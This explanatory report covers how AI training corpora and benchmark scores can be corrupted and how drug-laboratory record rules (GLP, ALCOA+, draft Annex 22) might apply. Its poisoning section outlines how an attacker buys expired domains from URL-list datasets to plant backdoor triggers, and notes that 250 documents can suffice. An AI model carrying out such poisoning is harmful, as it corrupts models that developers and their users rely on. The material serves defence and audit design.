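# Assuring the provenance and integrity of AI training and evaluation data

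## What can go wrong with training and test data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of documents, called its training corpus. The developer then tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and publishes the scores. Customers choose between models partly on those scores, and regulators have begun to ask what went into the corpus. Both the corpus and the scores can be wrong in ways that outsiders cannot see. Provenance is the documented record of who made a piece of data, when, and what anyone has done to it since. Integrity means that data are complete and unaltered since a stated time. Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals have long had to follow legal rules on both.

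### How a training corpus comes together

Most developers keep their corpus private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own, so its Olmo 3 models give the clearest view of the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and contained 252.6 billion documents. The team used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, most of them copies of one another. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, cutting repeated passages within documents left 9.7 billion. The team then used small automatic classifiers to sort the remaining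 documents by topic and quality, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About three quarters came from web pages, and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. One person reading a document every second, without a break, would need about 300 years to get through all 9.7 billion documents, so programs make nearly every decision about what stays in. The sequence of crawling, cleaning, removing copies and filtering is standard. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens.

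Commercial developers add material that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for the European Union covering the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and data from Anthropic's own crawler. It also lists licensed text and images, private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allow it, physical texts that the company acquired, and synthetic data, meaning data that other AI models generated. The form gives the size of the text corpus as a ticked box, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and describes the private datasets in one sentence, as covering diverse domains. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has a similar list and adds data that came directly from Google's workforce. Readers of documents like these learn which categories of data exist but very little about what is in them.

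All this produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training uses different data to turn it into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the usual kinds in its guide to attacks on machine learning: worked examples of ideal answers, then comparisons in which a person labels one answer as better than another, then prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. NIST labels the raw web text "low quality, large quantity" and the post-training sets the reverse. Increasingly, other models write the examples. Ettinger and colleagues used model-written reasoning for many of theirs, along with problems whose answers a program can check.

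Somebody commissioned or generated each post-training item for a purpose, so it is at least feasible to record who made it and when. This is hardly feasible for a web page from 2014. But Ettinger and colleagues found that small sets of task-like data can change a model's scores considerably, and NIST points out that developers may collect such data from large numbers of human participants, any of whom could be malicious.

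### How a benchmark score comes about

To make a benchmark, researchers write or collect tasks, attach a reference answer or an automatic check to each, and usually divide the tasks into splits. Developers may train a model on the training split. They use the validation split to choose between versions of the model, and they are supposed to keep the test split away from it until the final evaluation. Well-known benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, where the task is to repair real software.

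A score depends on at least five things: which version of the model ran, what prompt it received, what software ran the test, who or what marked the answers, and which results went into the report. A company can change the model behind an online service and keep the name, so the audit in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) recorded the time of each run for hosted models as well as the model's identifier. The audit also distinguished between marking stored answers again and generating new ones, which people tend to confuse. Anyone who has the stored answers can mark them again and get the same result every time, but generating new answers from the same model and settings may not reproduce the old ones exactly.

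The software that runs the test, called the harness or scaffold, matters a great deal when the task takes many steps. It controls what the model sees, which tools the model can use, how its output is read, and when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The scores of six leading models under the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points. Because this comparison changes the harness for only one model, it doesn't establish that harnesses matter more than models in general, and the paper limits that claim to long tasks and closely matched models. The comparison does show that a three-point gap between the scores two companies announce may mean nothing. How much the harness affects rankings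 also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the consistency of rankings across harnesses at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is very rough.

Marking also adds noise to test scores. A program checks the answers to some tasks, and a second AI model judges others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of the same 95 tasks, marked by an AI judge that wrote new criteria each time. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, even though nobody cheated. The tested model's behaviour also varied between runs, so the judge does not explain the whole spread.

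### Poisoning, contamination and fabrication

Poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker is likely to be an outsider acting against the developer. Often the aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. NIST describes an easy method that exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which the downloader fetches the pages. An attacker buys a few of the listed domains and puts new text at the old addresses. A small number of documents can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 planted documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

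Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in training data. Ettinger and colleagues searched the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training and found complete validation or test splits of some benchmarks in existing public datasets. One source was Flan, a collection whose makers openly put benchmark questions into templates to teach models to follow instructions. Contamination often involves no wrongdoing, because successive people can reuse a dataset until, a few years later, its test questions end up in training data.

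Contamination does not always raise the score, either. Ettinger and colleagues trained matched models with and without the leaked material. Some scores were substantially lower without it, including those on DROP, a reading test. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model trained without the leaked material did better. The team behind Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to a mismatch between the format of the leaked copies and the format of the test. The drops are also hard to interpret, because the cleaning removed training splits along with test splits (over 60,000 training examples for DROP alone), so some of the decline may come from losing legitimate training examples rather than leaked test questions.

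Some training data also falls into a grey area that a search for copied text cannot resolve. The Olmo 3 team generated 100 similar new problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the training split of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. In a trial run, these raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This is a permitted use of a training split, and the team disclosed it. It is unclear whether a gain like this reflects better mathematical ability or better preparation for MATH.

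Fabrication concerns results. The US government's Office of Research Integrity defines it as making up data or results, and distinguishes it from falsification, which includes changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. Neither includes honest error. With AI scores the two are hard to tell apart, and "fabrication" can cover both inventing results and altering them until they no longer reflect what happened. If a company had carried out those 23 runs, picked out the 76.8%, and announced it as the result of a single run, the report would be false even though the number was real. The likely wrongdoer in such cases is the party that publishes the result.

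Whose records a checker can rely on depends on who caused the problem. A developer whose data has been poisoned by someone else wants to find the poison, and will keep honest logs if they help. A developer with a contaminated corpus has less motive to look, since contamination may inflate its model's scores, but it has no need to lie about what it finds. A developer that has invented a score could also have falsified its logs, so a checker needs evidence the developer couldn't have secretly altered, or a way to rerun the test.

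### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People call data "trustworthy" to mean several different things. Origin is where a document came from. Authenticity means that it came from the person or organisation it names. A forged letter has an origin, the forger, but it isn't authentic. Integrity means that the data is complete and hasn't been altered since a stated moment. Truth is whether the content matches the world.

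Data can be authentic, unaltered and of known origin, and still be false. For example, a laboratory might issue a correctly dated toxicology report, signed by its director, stating that a solvent caused no liver damage in 40 rats. No one alters the report afterwards, but the technician never examined the livers, and six of them were diseased. If a crawler collected this report, it would be among the best-documented items in the corpus. Conversely, data of unknown origin can be entirely correct, such as an anonymous, undated multiplication table that has been retyped twice.

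The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) similarly distinguishes accuracy (whether data reflect real values), credibility (whether the sources are trustworthy), traceability (whether a log shows origin and changes) and auditability (whether someone can review how people handled the data). The solvent report would do well on the last three. It might even pass on accuracy, because one of the guidebook's accuracy checks is whether data match verified sources, and here the verified source is wrong. The guidebook also lists fifteen common causes of poor data. Only one is deliberate tampering, and most of the others are mundane, such as typing mistakes, software bugs and missing documentation.

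### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools recur in proposals for protecting data, and each of them bears on some of these properties and leaves truth alone.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file, even of one bit, gives a different one. For SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. Corpus builders use hashes to find exact copies, and the pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) cut 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion that way. Hashes also help protect against attackers who buy up old domains. NIST notes that if a dataset's publisher releases a hash of each page along with its address, the downloader can recompute the hash and reject any page that doesn't match. But this check also rejects pages whose owners only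 fixed a typo, and it can't detect a page that was poisoned before the publisher computed its hash. Hashes can't identify near-copies either, since moving one comma produces an unrelated hash, so Ettinger and colleagues needed a separate method for those.

To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature for that particular file. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm that the signature and file belong together. Forging a signature for a new file without the private key is computationally infeasible, so a valid signature is good evidence of integrity, and of authenticity as far as the owner has kept the key safe. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how this works under C2PA, an industry standard for labelling media. A camera can sign a photograph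 together with its time and place. If someone crops the photograph, the signature is no longer valid. Editing software can sign the new version, but then people must trust the editing software. A signer can also set the clock to any time. A date becomes convincing when someone independent received the file's hash at that time.

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope left in full view. Balan and colleagues give two requirements for it: it reveals nothing about its contents (hiding), and its owner can't later open it to show something else (binding). A developer could publish a commitment to its training set on the day it releases a model and open it a year later for a regulator. A hash alone is binding but not always hiding. If the secret is a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, there are only 1,001 possibilities, so a rival can hash every one and see which matches. Practical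 schemes therefore mix in a long random number. A commitment can't show that the model was actually trained on the committed data.

The director of the toxicology laboratory could use all three tools on the solvent report, and every check would succeed.

People who work on the problem disagree about how to solve it. Some want AI developers to keep records as drug-safety laboratories do, and inspectors to read them. Others want developers to prove cryptographically which data they used and which computation they ran, so that nobody has to trust the record-keeper. Still others would rely little on records or proofs and would test the finished model on questions it can't have seen.

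## How regulated laboratories keep their data honest

Drug and chemical laboratories haven't always kept records that an inspector could check. In the early 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the newly founded Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether drugs, food additives and pesticides were safe enough to sell. They ran few tests themselves and instead read the reports of tests that manufacturers commissioned, often from contract laboratories. The largest private laboratory in the country was Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), in Illinois. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in private US laboratories. That total covers IBT's quarter of a century in business (The Amicus Journal, 1983).

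### What happened at Industrial Bio-Test

Rosner and Markowitz drew on company documents that emerged in lawsuits against Monsanto, the chemical company that was IBT's biggest customer. Both have served as expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing Monsanto, so they are not neutral, but their account of the fraud rests largely on sworn testimony and a criminal case. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, said wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Some dead rats decomposed so badly that a pathologist had no tissue left to examine. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it.

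According to Smith, nobody had weighed the rats at some of the intervals in a long-term study of PCBs, industrial chemicals that had turned up in wildlife and people around the world. He plotted every weight he could find, then watched his supervisor, Paul Wright, make up numbers to fill the gaps. IBT also changed a conclusion at Monsanto's request. A draft it sent the company in 1975 called one PCB "slightly tumorigenic", and a Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead.

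The fraud began to emerge in 1976, when a routine FDA inspection found discrepancies between IBT's raw data and its reports, according to *Testing fraud* (2005), a Monsanto backgrounder. In 1981 a federal grand jury indicted Wright and three others over a study of TCC, an antibacterial used in soap. According to the indictment, they had presented the study as lasting 24 months, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and had understated how many animals died. In 1983 a Chicago court convicted three of the four.

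Sources disagree about how much of IBT's work was worthless. Cook's essay *Good Laboratory Practice versus CLIA* gives the often-repeated figure of 618 invalid studies out of 867, or 71%, but cites no source for it. The essay also puts the number of guilty managers at four, while EPA (1983) reported three. *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (Common Dreams, 2017) quotes the transcript of a meeting at which EPA accepted that over 80% of IBT's results were invalid. The figures may differ partly because of what "invalid" meant. EPA presumed a study invalid if the pesticide maker had chosen not to audit it, according to what appears to be a page from the agency's own summary of the review. The figure of 618 out of 867 remains unconfirmed, but both accounts put the share well above half.

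FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations in December 1978, and they took effect the following June. They govern how laboratories plan, run, record and check non-clinical safety studies, which use animals, cells or other test systems rather than patients. The rules cover studies that a company intends to submit to the agency and exempt exploratory work, such as a short trial to find a suitable dose. FDA told companies that they must still submit the results of those trials in its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), a collection of answers to laboratories' questions. EPA issued matching standards for pesticides and toxic substances in November 1983, citing the IBT allegations as the reason.

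### From the protocol to the archive

EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) and FDA's regulations prescribe nearly the same steps. A study begins on the day its director signs a written protocol, which states the objectives and methods. Any later change, such as weighing the animals monthly instead of weekly, also needs approval and a record. These requirements make it hard for a laboratory to redefine what it set out to measure after seeing the results.

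One person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study, from its technical conduct to the interpretation of the results. FDA refused to allow two directors at once because it wanted a single point of control. The director needn't witness every observation but must make sure staff record them all accurately, including unexpected ones. FDA enforces this rule. In 2025 a Chinese laboratory tried to attribute suspicious tissue scores to a pathologist who had since resigned. FDA (2026) rejected the explanation, partly because the study director had signed the same records.

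A quality assurance unit inside the company checks the study. Its members may not help run a study they check, though they may work on others. The unit keeps a master schedule of every GLP study at the laboratory, with its sponsor, director and status, which makes it harder to hide a study with unwelcome results. It inspects each study while it is under way, about every three months if the study lasts longer than six. At the end, the unit compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement in the report giving the dates of its inspections.

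That last comparison covers only a sample. A long study can produce several hundred thousand observations, and FDA accepted in 1979 that no unit could trace them all. It expected the unit to trace a random selection, but it set no minimum accuracy. It did not expect the unit to recheck calculations, since the scientists would already have done that. Even so, the rules were expensive. The president of one large contract laboratory said the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and blamed GLP for half the increase.

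Raw data are the original worksheets, notes, photographs and instrument readings needed to reconstruct the study and evaluate the report. Staff write each entry promptly, in permanent ink, then sign and date it. Cook explains that anyone who corrects an entry has to leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. If a technician writes 312 g for a guinea pig that weighed 321 g, the corrected page shows both numbers.

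When the study ends, everything goes into an archive that only authorised staff can enter. This includes specimens, such as tissue slides, so that a second pathologist can examine the same organs. In the solvent example, a second examination could have found the six diseased livers. Laboratories also keep a reserve sample of the test substance so that a chemist can later find out what the animals actually received.

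Government inspectors then check the laboratory. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice* (2025), the manual for its inspectors, sets a target of about one visit every two years. Visits to commercial laboratories are unannounced unless the FDA office in charge decides otherwise. Inspectors choose studies from the master schedule, compare the reports with the raw data and, if possible, go with the employee who fetches the records. Under a 1978 agreement described by EPA (2014), FDA inspects laboratories that test for health effects. EPA mainly inspects environmental laboratories and audits data from both kinds of laboratory.

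If a laboratory refuses an inspection, EPA won't rely on its data to approve a product. The company may still have to submit the results, so it can't use the refusal to hide bad ones. Applicants must also include a signed statement about whether the study followed Good Laboratory Practice, and a false statement can cost them the product's permit or lead to prosecution. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) allows the agency to disqualify a laboratory and make the disqualification public.

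### Why inspectors don't read the quality unit's findings

FDA inspectors don't normally ask for the quality assurance unit's own findings. FDA (2007) wants internal audits to be "candid and meaningful", and an auditor who expects the regulator to see every criticism has a motive to record fewer. FDA can ask the firm to certify that it carried out the audits and corrected any problems, and it can obtain the reports in litigation or with a warrant. EPA's rules similarly exempt these findings, but its inspectors may see when each internal inspection happened, which part of the study it covered and who carried it out.

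Those facts alone can expose a sham audit. Jiangsu Kerbio, a Chinese laboratory that tests medical devices, issued 63 final reports with a signature attesting that the quality unit had audited the protocol, raw data and report. Inspectors found a record of a raw-data audit for only three, according to FDA's warning letter to the company, *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025).

Under this policy, regulators may not learn of a serious problem that the quality unit found and management ignored. FDA has dropped a similar exemption for device manufacturers. Its new quality rules, in force since February 2026, no longer shield their internal audit reports, a change that LeBlanc (2024) pointed out to industry colleagues in *FDA inspections*. Those rules apply to manufacturing and do not change the GLP policy.

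### ALCOA+

Regulators use the acronym ALCOA+ for the qualities they want in a record: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, plus complete, consistent, enduring and available. These terms are easiest to understand through examples of failure. Those below come from the Kerbio inspection and from FDA's account of an inspection at CCIC Huatongwei, a device-testing laboratory in Suzhou (*CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd*, 2025).

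| Property | Meaning | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who did the work, and on which animal or sample | Huatongwei's tissue slides carried only the numbers 1 to 20, with no study number |
| Legible | People can read it | Some of those numbers, in pencil, were no longer readable |
| Contemporaneous | Staff make the entry when they do the work | An inspector watched a Kerbio employee fill in observations and weights for days 1 to 26 of a study |
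| Original | The first recording survives, or a verified exact copy | Huatongwei used a machine to test for fever-causing substances but kept only handwritten copies of its readings |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | Nine Huatongwei studies contained photocopied pages of data from other studies, signatures included |
| Complete | Nothing is missing | Kerbio had week-2 weights for 5 of 20 animals, and none for week 3 |
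| Consistent | Entries agree with one another, and the times are possible | One Kerbio employee apparently shaved three rabbits and weighed three others at exactly 17:19 |
| Enduring | The record lasts as long as the rules require | Huatongwei had not kept the tissue slides from one implant study |
| Available | Staff can produce it on request | Up to eight Huatongwei employees took over two hours to find the records of eight studies |

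Many of these failings could come from carelessness, but photocopying a colleague's signature into a new study is unlikely to be an accident. Accuracy is the hardest of the nine to check, because a technician can invent a weight and still write it down promptly, legibly and in ink. To catch that, an inspector needs a surviving specimen, a second measurement, or a pattern that real animals wouldn't produce.

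### Electronic records

A person can overwrite a number in a computer file without leaving a visible trace, a problem that ink records had largely avoided. FDA responded with 21 CFR Part 11, a regulation that took effect in 1997. It requires laboratories to validate their systems, restrict access to them, and keep an audit trail, which is a log the computer makes automatically of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. Some systems also log who opened a record. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the laboratory must keep the log for as long as the record. An electronic signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

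In 2003 FDA narrowed its reading of Part 11 and said it did not intend to enforce some of the requirements, including those on validation and audit trails. Laboratories still had to meet the underlying record-keeping rules, including GLP.

Later guidance pays more attention to how people get around such controls. In its 2018 guidance on drug manufacturing, FDA tells firms not to share logins and to review the audit trail along with the data. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), in guidance from the same year that also covers GLP, advises that users shouldn't be able to switch off the audit trail and that people with a direct interest in the data shouldn't hold administrator rights. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose GLP principles allow member countries to accept each other's studies, issued its own guidance in 2021. It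 asks laboratories to assess the risks to data at each stage, from creation to disposal, and to put the tightest controls on the data that matter most.

Huatongwei fell well short of this. FDA found that its pathologist and study director passed tissue results to each other on a USB device that had a shared password and was kept in an unlocked cabinet. FDA had announced its inspection on 27 December 2024, and computer timestamps showed that all the study folders on the archivist's portable drive were changed around 5 January, the day before the inspectors arrived. Staff said they had never archived any study protocols and had been adding them ahead of the visit.

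### Fraud under GLP

GLP has not ended fraud. Critics often cite Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that measured pesticide residues in crops and whose owner went to prison in the 1990s for falsifying results. The case is a weaker test of GLP than it looks because much of Craven's work predated the relevant rules. EPA extended its GLP rules to residue studies only in October 1989, and the investigation became public in 1991.

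In February 2024 FDA warned of an "alarming" rise in fabricated or duplicated test data in applications for medical devices, MedTech Dive reported, and a week later its inspectors visited Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin. They found a study in which many animals had gained exactly 0.5 g, which Mid-Link's study directors agreed was impossible. FDA also compared the laboratory's reports and found identical or nearly identical results in tests from different dates, and identical sets of starting weights in different groups of guinea pigs. In February 2025 it announced that it would reject all data from Mid-Link's studies until the company dealt with the problem (FDA, 2025). FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* records the same penalty for SDWH, a laboratory at Soochow University.

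Huatongwei was next, in June 2026. Inspectors had already found the photocopies, and FDA had since compared the laboratory's reports and found the same pairs of before-and-after guinea pig weights in studies of different devices, sometimes with the same animal number. The recorded weights of other guinea pigs rose in almost perfectly straight lines. In seven implant studies, staff operated on 84 rabbits at 560 sites and recorded no bleeding or other reaction.

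Huatongwei argued that similar animals in similar conditions grow alike, and suggested that poor care might explain the similarity. FDA replied that animals vary even in well-controlled conditions and that poor care would make them vary more. Some of the certificates Huatongwei sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data FDA was already refusing.

Internal checking failed in these cases. At Kerbio, the quality unit had not identified any of the irregularities that FDA's inspectors found. But the duty to keep raw data helped expose the copying, because inspectors could compare the original pages and see the same pen strokes week after week. FDA could also compare weights across studies because it held many reports from the same laboratory. A forger who invented new, realistically irregular numbers for every study would be much harder to catch. Nobody knows how many have done so, so the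 number of known frauds is a poor guide to how well GLP works. The rise that FDA noticed may be partly due to searching harder.

When FDA rejects a laboratory's data as fraudulent, device makers that relied on the data can't get their products authorised, even if they didn't know of the fraud. FDA has told device makers to verify outside laboratories' results themselves before submitting them.

### Good records of a poor experiment

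Critics also object that GLP certifies the record-keeping and not the science. John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued this in 2009 over bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. US and European regulators had relied heavily on a few industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses, and had given little weight to a much larger number of non-GLP academic studies that reported effects. The critics pointed out that one of the GLP studies had used a strain of rat that is relatively insensitive to oestrogen. A laboratory using such a rat can follow every rule for approving protocols, recording data and archiving slides, and still have little chance of detecting the effect.

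Regulators accept the distinction. The OECD defines GLP as a quality system for the organisation and conditions of a study. Separate test guidelines cover methods, and agencies' own scientists judge whether a study answers the question. When EPA reviewed IBT's work, it first checked whether the raw data supported the report, and only then whether the study met the agency's scientific guidelines. Regulators prefer GLP studies because reviewers can go back to the raw data, which they can seldom do with academic papers.

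GLP rules cover some of the science. Laboratories have to test animal feed for contaminants that might interfere with the result. FDA explained in 1979 that feed with varying oestrogenic activity had invalidated studies of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen. But no GLP rule requires laboratories to choose a more sensitive rat. The critics are right that compliance is poor evidence of a good design, and an agency that rejects studies for lack of GLP may lose better experiments than the ones it keeps. That is a reason to judge the design separately, but it doesn't weaken the case for demanding raw data from a company that stands to profit from the result.

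Rosner and Markowitz doubt that rules can solve the problem while industry has so much influence over the laboratories that test its products. Sponsors still put pressure on laboratories, as Monsanto did over IBT's wording in 1975. At Kerbio, FDA found 12 studies in which the director had changed details of the tested product, such as its material, size or lot number, at the sponsor's request after the tests were over.

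## The case for applying laboratory record rules to AI

The sponsors who wanted better results from IBT and Kerbio had to pressure an outside laboratory. An AI developer usually builds the model, runs the benchmark, marks the answers and announces the score itself, and outsiders seldom see the answers. Because no second party has to sign off on the results, the case for compulsory records and outside inspectors is, if anything, stronger than it was in toxicology.

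Records are especially useful for exposing what a company left out. If a developer announced only the best of 23 runs, as in the earlier example, repeating the test would probably give a lower score, but the developer could attribute the difference to chance. A master schedule like those GLP laboratories keep, with each run entered as it starts, would show the other 22.

Record-keeping rules also make results harder to fake. To fake a score alone, a developer has to invent only one number. If it must also keep every answer, with the time and the model version, it has to invent thousands of entries that are consistent with one another. This protection is weaker for AI evaluations than for rat studies, because a language model could write the false answers in an afternoon and there are no tissue slides to check them against. An inspector would therefore want at least one record from outside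 the developer's control, such as a cloud provider's log of the computing time.

### ALCOA+ for a corpus and a benchmark run

WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* applies ALCOA+ across regulated work on medicines, including clinical research and production, so none of the ALCOA+ criteria depends on animal studies or paper records. To apply them to AI, someone has to decide what counts as the original record, who its author is, and how promptly entries must be made.

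For a web page, the best candidate for the original is the file the crawler received, before any software extracted the text. For a benchmark answer, it is the model's whole output, before a program picks out the part to mark. The author, for this purpose, is whoever made the record, not necessarily whoever wrote the page. Pharmastate Academy's *DATA INTEGRITY*, a training text for the drug industry, allows the originator of data to be a computer system, so a crawler could qualify. Contemporaneous logging means that the software writes each entry as the event happens. A data sheet that a team writes from memory the week before a release would fail this requirement, much like the protocols that Huatongwei's staff added just before FDA arrived.

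| Property | Training corpus | Benchmark run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Each document has a source address or supplier, and each change names the program version or person that made it | The log names the model version, the harness, the marker and the person who started the run |
| Legible | An inspector can open and search the files and logs | Prompts and answers are in readable text, with a key to any codes |
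| Contemporaneous | The crawler logs each page as it fetches it, and each filter logs its own run | The system stamps each answer with the time it arrives |
| Original | The developer keeps the file as the crawler received it, or a verified copy | The developer keeps the model's first full output for every task |
| Accurate | The stored text matches what the page contained at that time, whether or not the page was right | The published score follows from the stored answers |
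| Complete | The log covers what the filters removed, and includes post-training data | The log covers every run, including abandoned and disappointing ones |
| Consistent | At each stage, documents kept and documents removed add up to documents received | Times and totals agree, and no answer is older than the model |
| Enduring | The records last at least as long as the model is in use | The answers last as long as the company advertises the score |
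| Available | Staff can produce the history of any document an inspector picks | Staff can produce any answer an inspector picks |

The benchmark column is close to what a careful research team could already do. The corpus column requires much more, particularly under "complete", because filtering and deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline discarded over 96% of the documents.

A developer could meet all nine requirements and still have a poor corpus. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) separates integrity, which ALCOA+ defines, from quality, which is fitness for a particular use. It reviews 62 studies and identifies 15 dimensions of quality for medical training data. A complete and perfectly logged set of scans from a single hospital might do badly on several of them, such as variety.

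### Draft Annex 22

Medicines inspectors have already drafted rules for AI test data. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates, opened a consultation on a six-page draft, *Annex 22*. The annex would become part of the EU guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), which govern how companies make medicines. A typical model covered by it might use photographs of tablets to reject the cracked ones.

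Before testing starts, an expert in the manufacturing process has to set the acceptance criteria, and the company has to approve them in writing. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of whatever the model replaces, so a company that wants to replace human tablet inspectors first has to know how many cracked tablets they miss. A written test plan specifies the data, the steps and the calculations. If the company departs from the plan, fails a criterion or leaves out some of the test data, it has to investigate and justify this. The plan serves much the same purpose as a GLP protocol.

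Section 6 of the draft covers custody of the test data. A company must either collect the data after it has finished training and validating the model, or separate them from the common pool before training begins. In the second case:

- nobody who develops or trains the model may ever have had access to the test data
- the data sit behind access controls, with an audit trail of who opened or changed them
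- no copies exist anywhere else
- the company records which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

Staff who have seen the test data are not allowed to work on training the same model. Where an organisation can't keep people apart, a two-person rule applies, under which someone who may have seen the data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

The count of uses matters because repeated use can make a test set's scores misleading, even if the team never copies it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 500 questions, and each version would get 70% of questions right in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 74% on average. Someone who sees only the best score can't tell that luck produced the extra four points, but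 if they also knew the count, they would have reason to suspect it.

The draft covers training data in much less detail. It has no rules on where the data come from or who may alter them, so it offers a model for the table's benchmark column but very little for the corpus column.

### Whether language models will come under it

Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. In non-critical applications, manufacturers may use language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking the output, and they may follow the draft's principles where these fit. The exclusion therefore concerns the use of language models in manufacturing,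 not whether the test-data rules would suit them.

The exclusion may not last. The European Medicines Agency, whose inspectors led the drafting, counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and recorded an industry request to allow language models in critical uses under suitable controls (EMA, 2026). *Innovation and Regulation* (McGhee, 2026), an unvetted summary of a talk by the Danish medicines inspector Ib Alstrup, puts the number of comments at 5,600 and describes three options under debate: keep the ban, allow language models with human oversight, or allow them with technical safeguards. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop on the subject in June and July 2026, the agency was still considering what to do.

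EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

Its author, the consultant Sachin Bhandari, gives an example relevant to the second option. A client's AI tool sorted manufacturing incidents by risk, and the quality team approved each decision. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When an incident report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the risk low or medium, even though some of those incidents should have been rated high. The people approving decisions one at a time missed the error because each decision looked plausible. Reviewers found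 it only when they compared several months of decisions by site, which they could do because the client had kept a complete log.

### What a language model developer would have to change

A developer might want to advertise how well its new model answers questions about handling solvents safely. At present it could download a public set of 1,000 questions, run the model on them every week during training, and announce the final score. Section 6 would rule this out because copies of a public test set exist all over the world.

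The developer could try setting some documents aside from its web crawl before training. That would work for photographs of tablets, but a question removed from one web page may survive on a hundred others. So the developer would have to pay chemists to write 1,000 new questions and keep them off the internet. The chemists could write them at any time if the questions were kept secret, or after training had finished. Waiting until after training is simpler for the first release, but developers keep updating their models. If the developer retrains the model three months later, the chemists will have to write new questions unless the first set has stayed secret.

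Next, the company needs a separate test team with its own storage. Running the test can create forbidden copies of the questions, because questions sent through the company's ordinary chat service may be logged, and chat logs can become training data. The test team would need a private copy of the model, or a service that keeps no logs outside the team's own archive. Using an AI judge from another company would raise the same problem.

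The weekly runs would have to use a different set of questions, which the developer could look at as often as it liked. Each use of the locked set would go into a register with the date and the model version.

Staffing would probably cause the most difficulty. When a test gives odd results, engineers usually read the model's answers to find out whether the harness is at fault. Under section 6, an engineer who had read the locked questions couldn't go back to training that model. A large developer could hire dedicated test engineers, but a company of ten might have to rely on the two-person rule. It's unclear how someone who launches hundreds of automatic training jobs would work in a pair.

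None of this requires new technology, and an inspector could check much of it by comparing the access log with the list of people who trained the model. The developer could no longer compare its score with its competitors' scores unless they all let the same outside body hold the questions.

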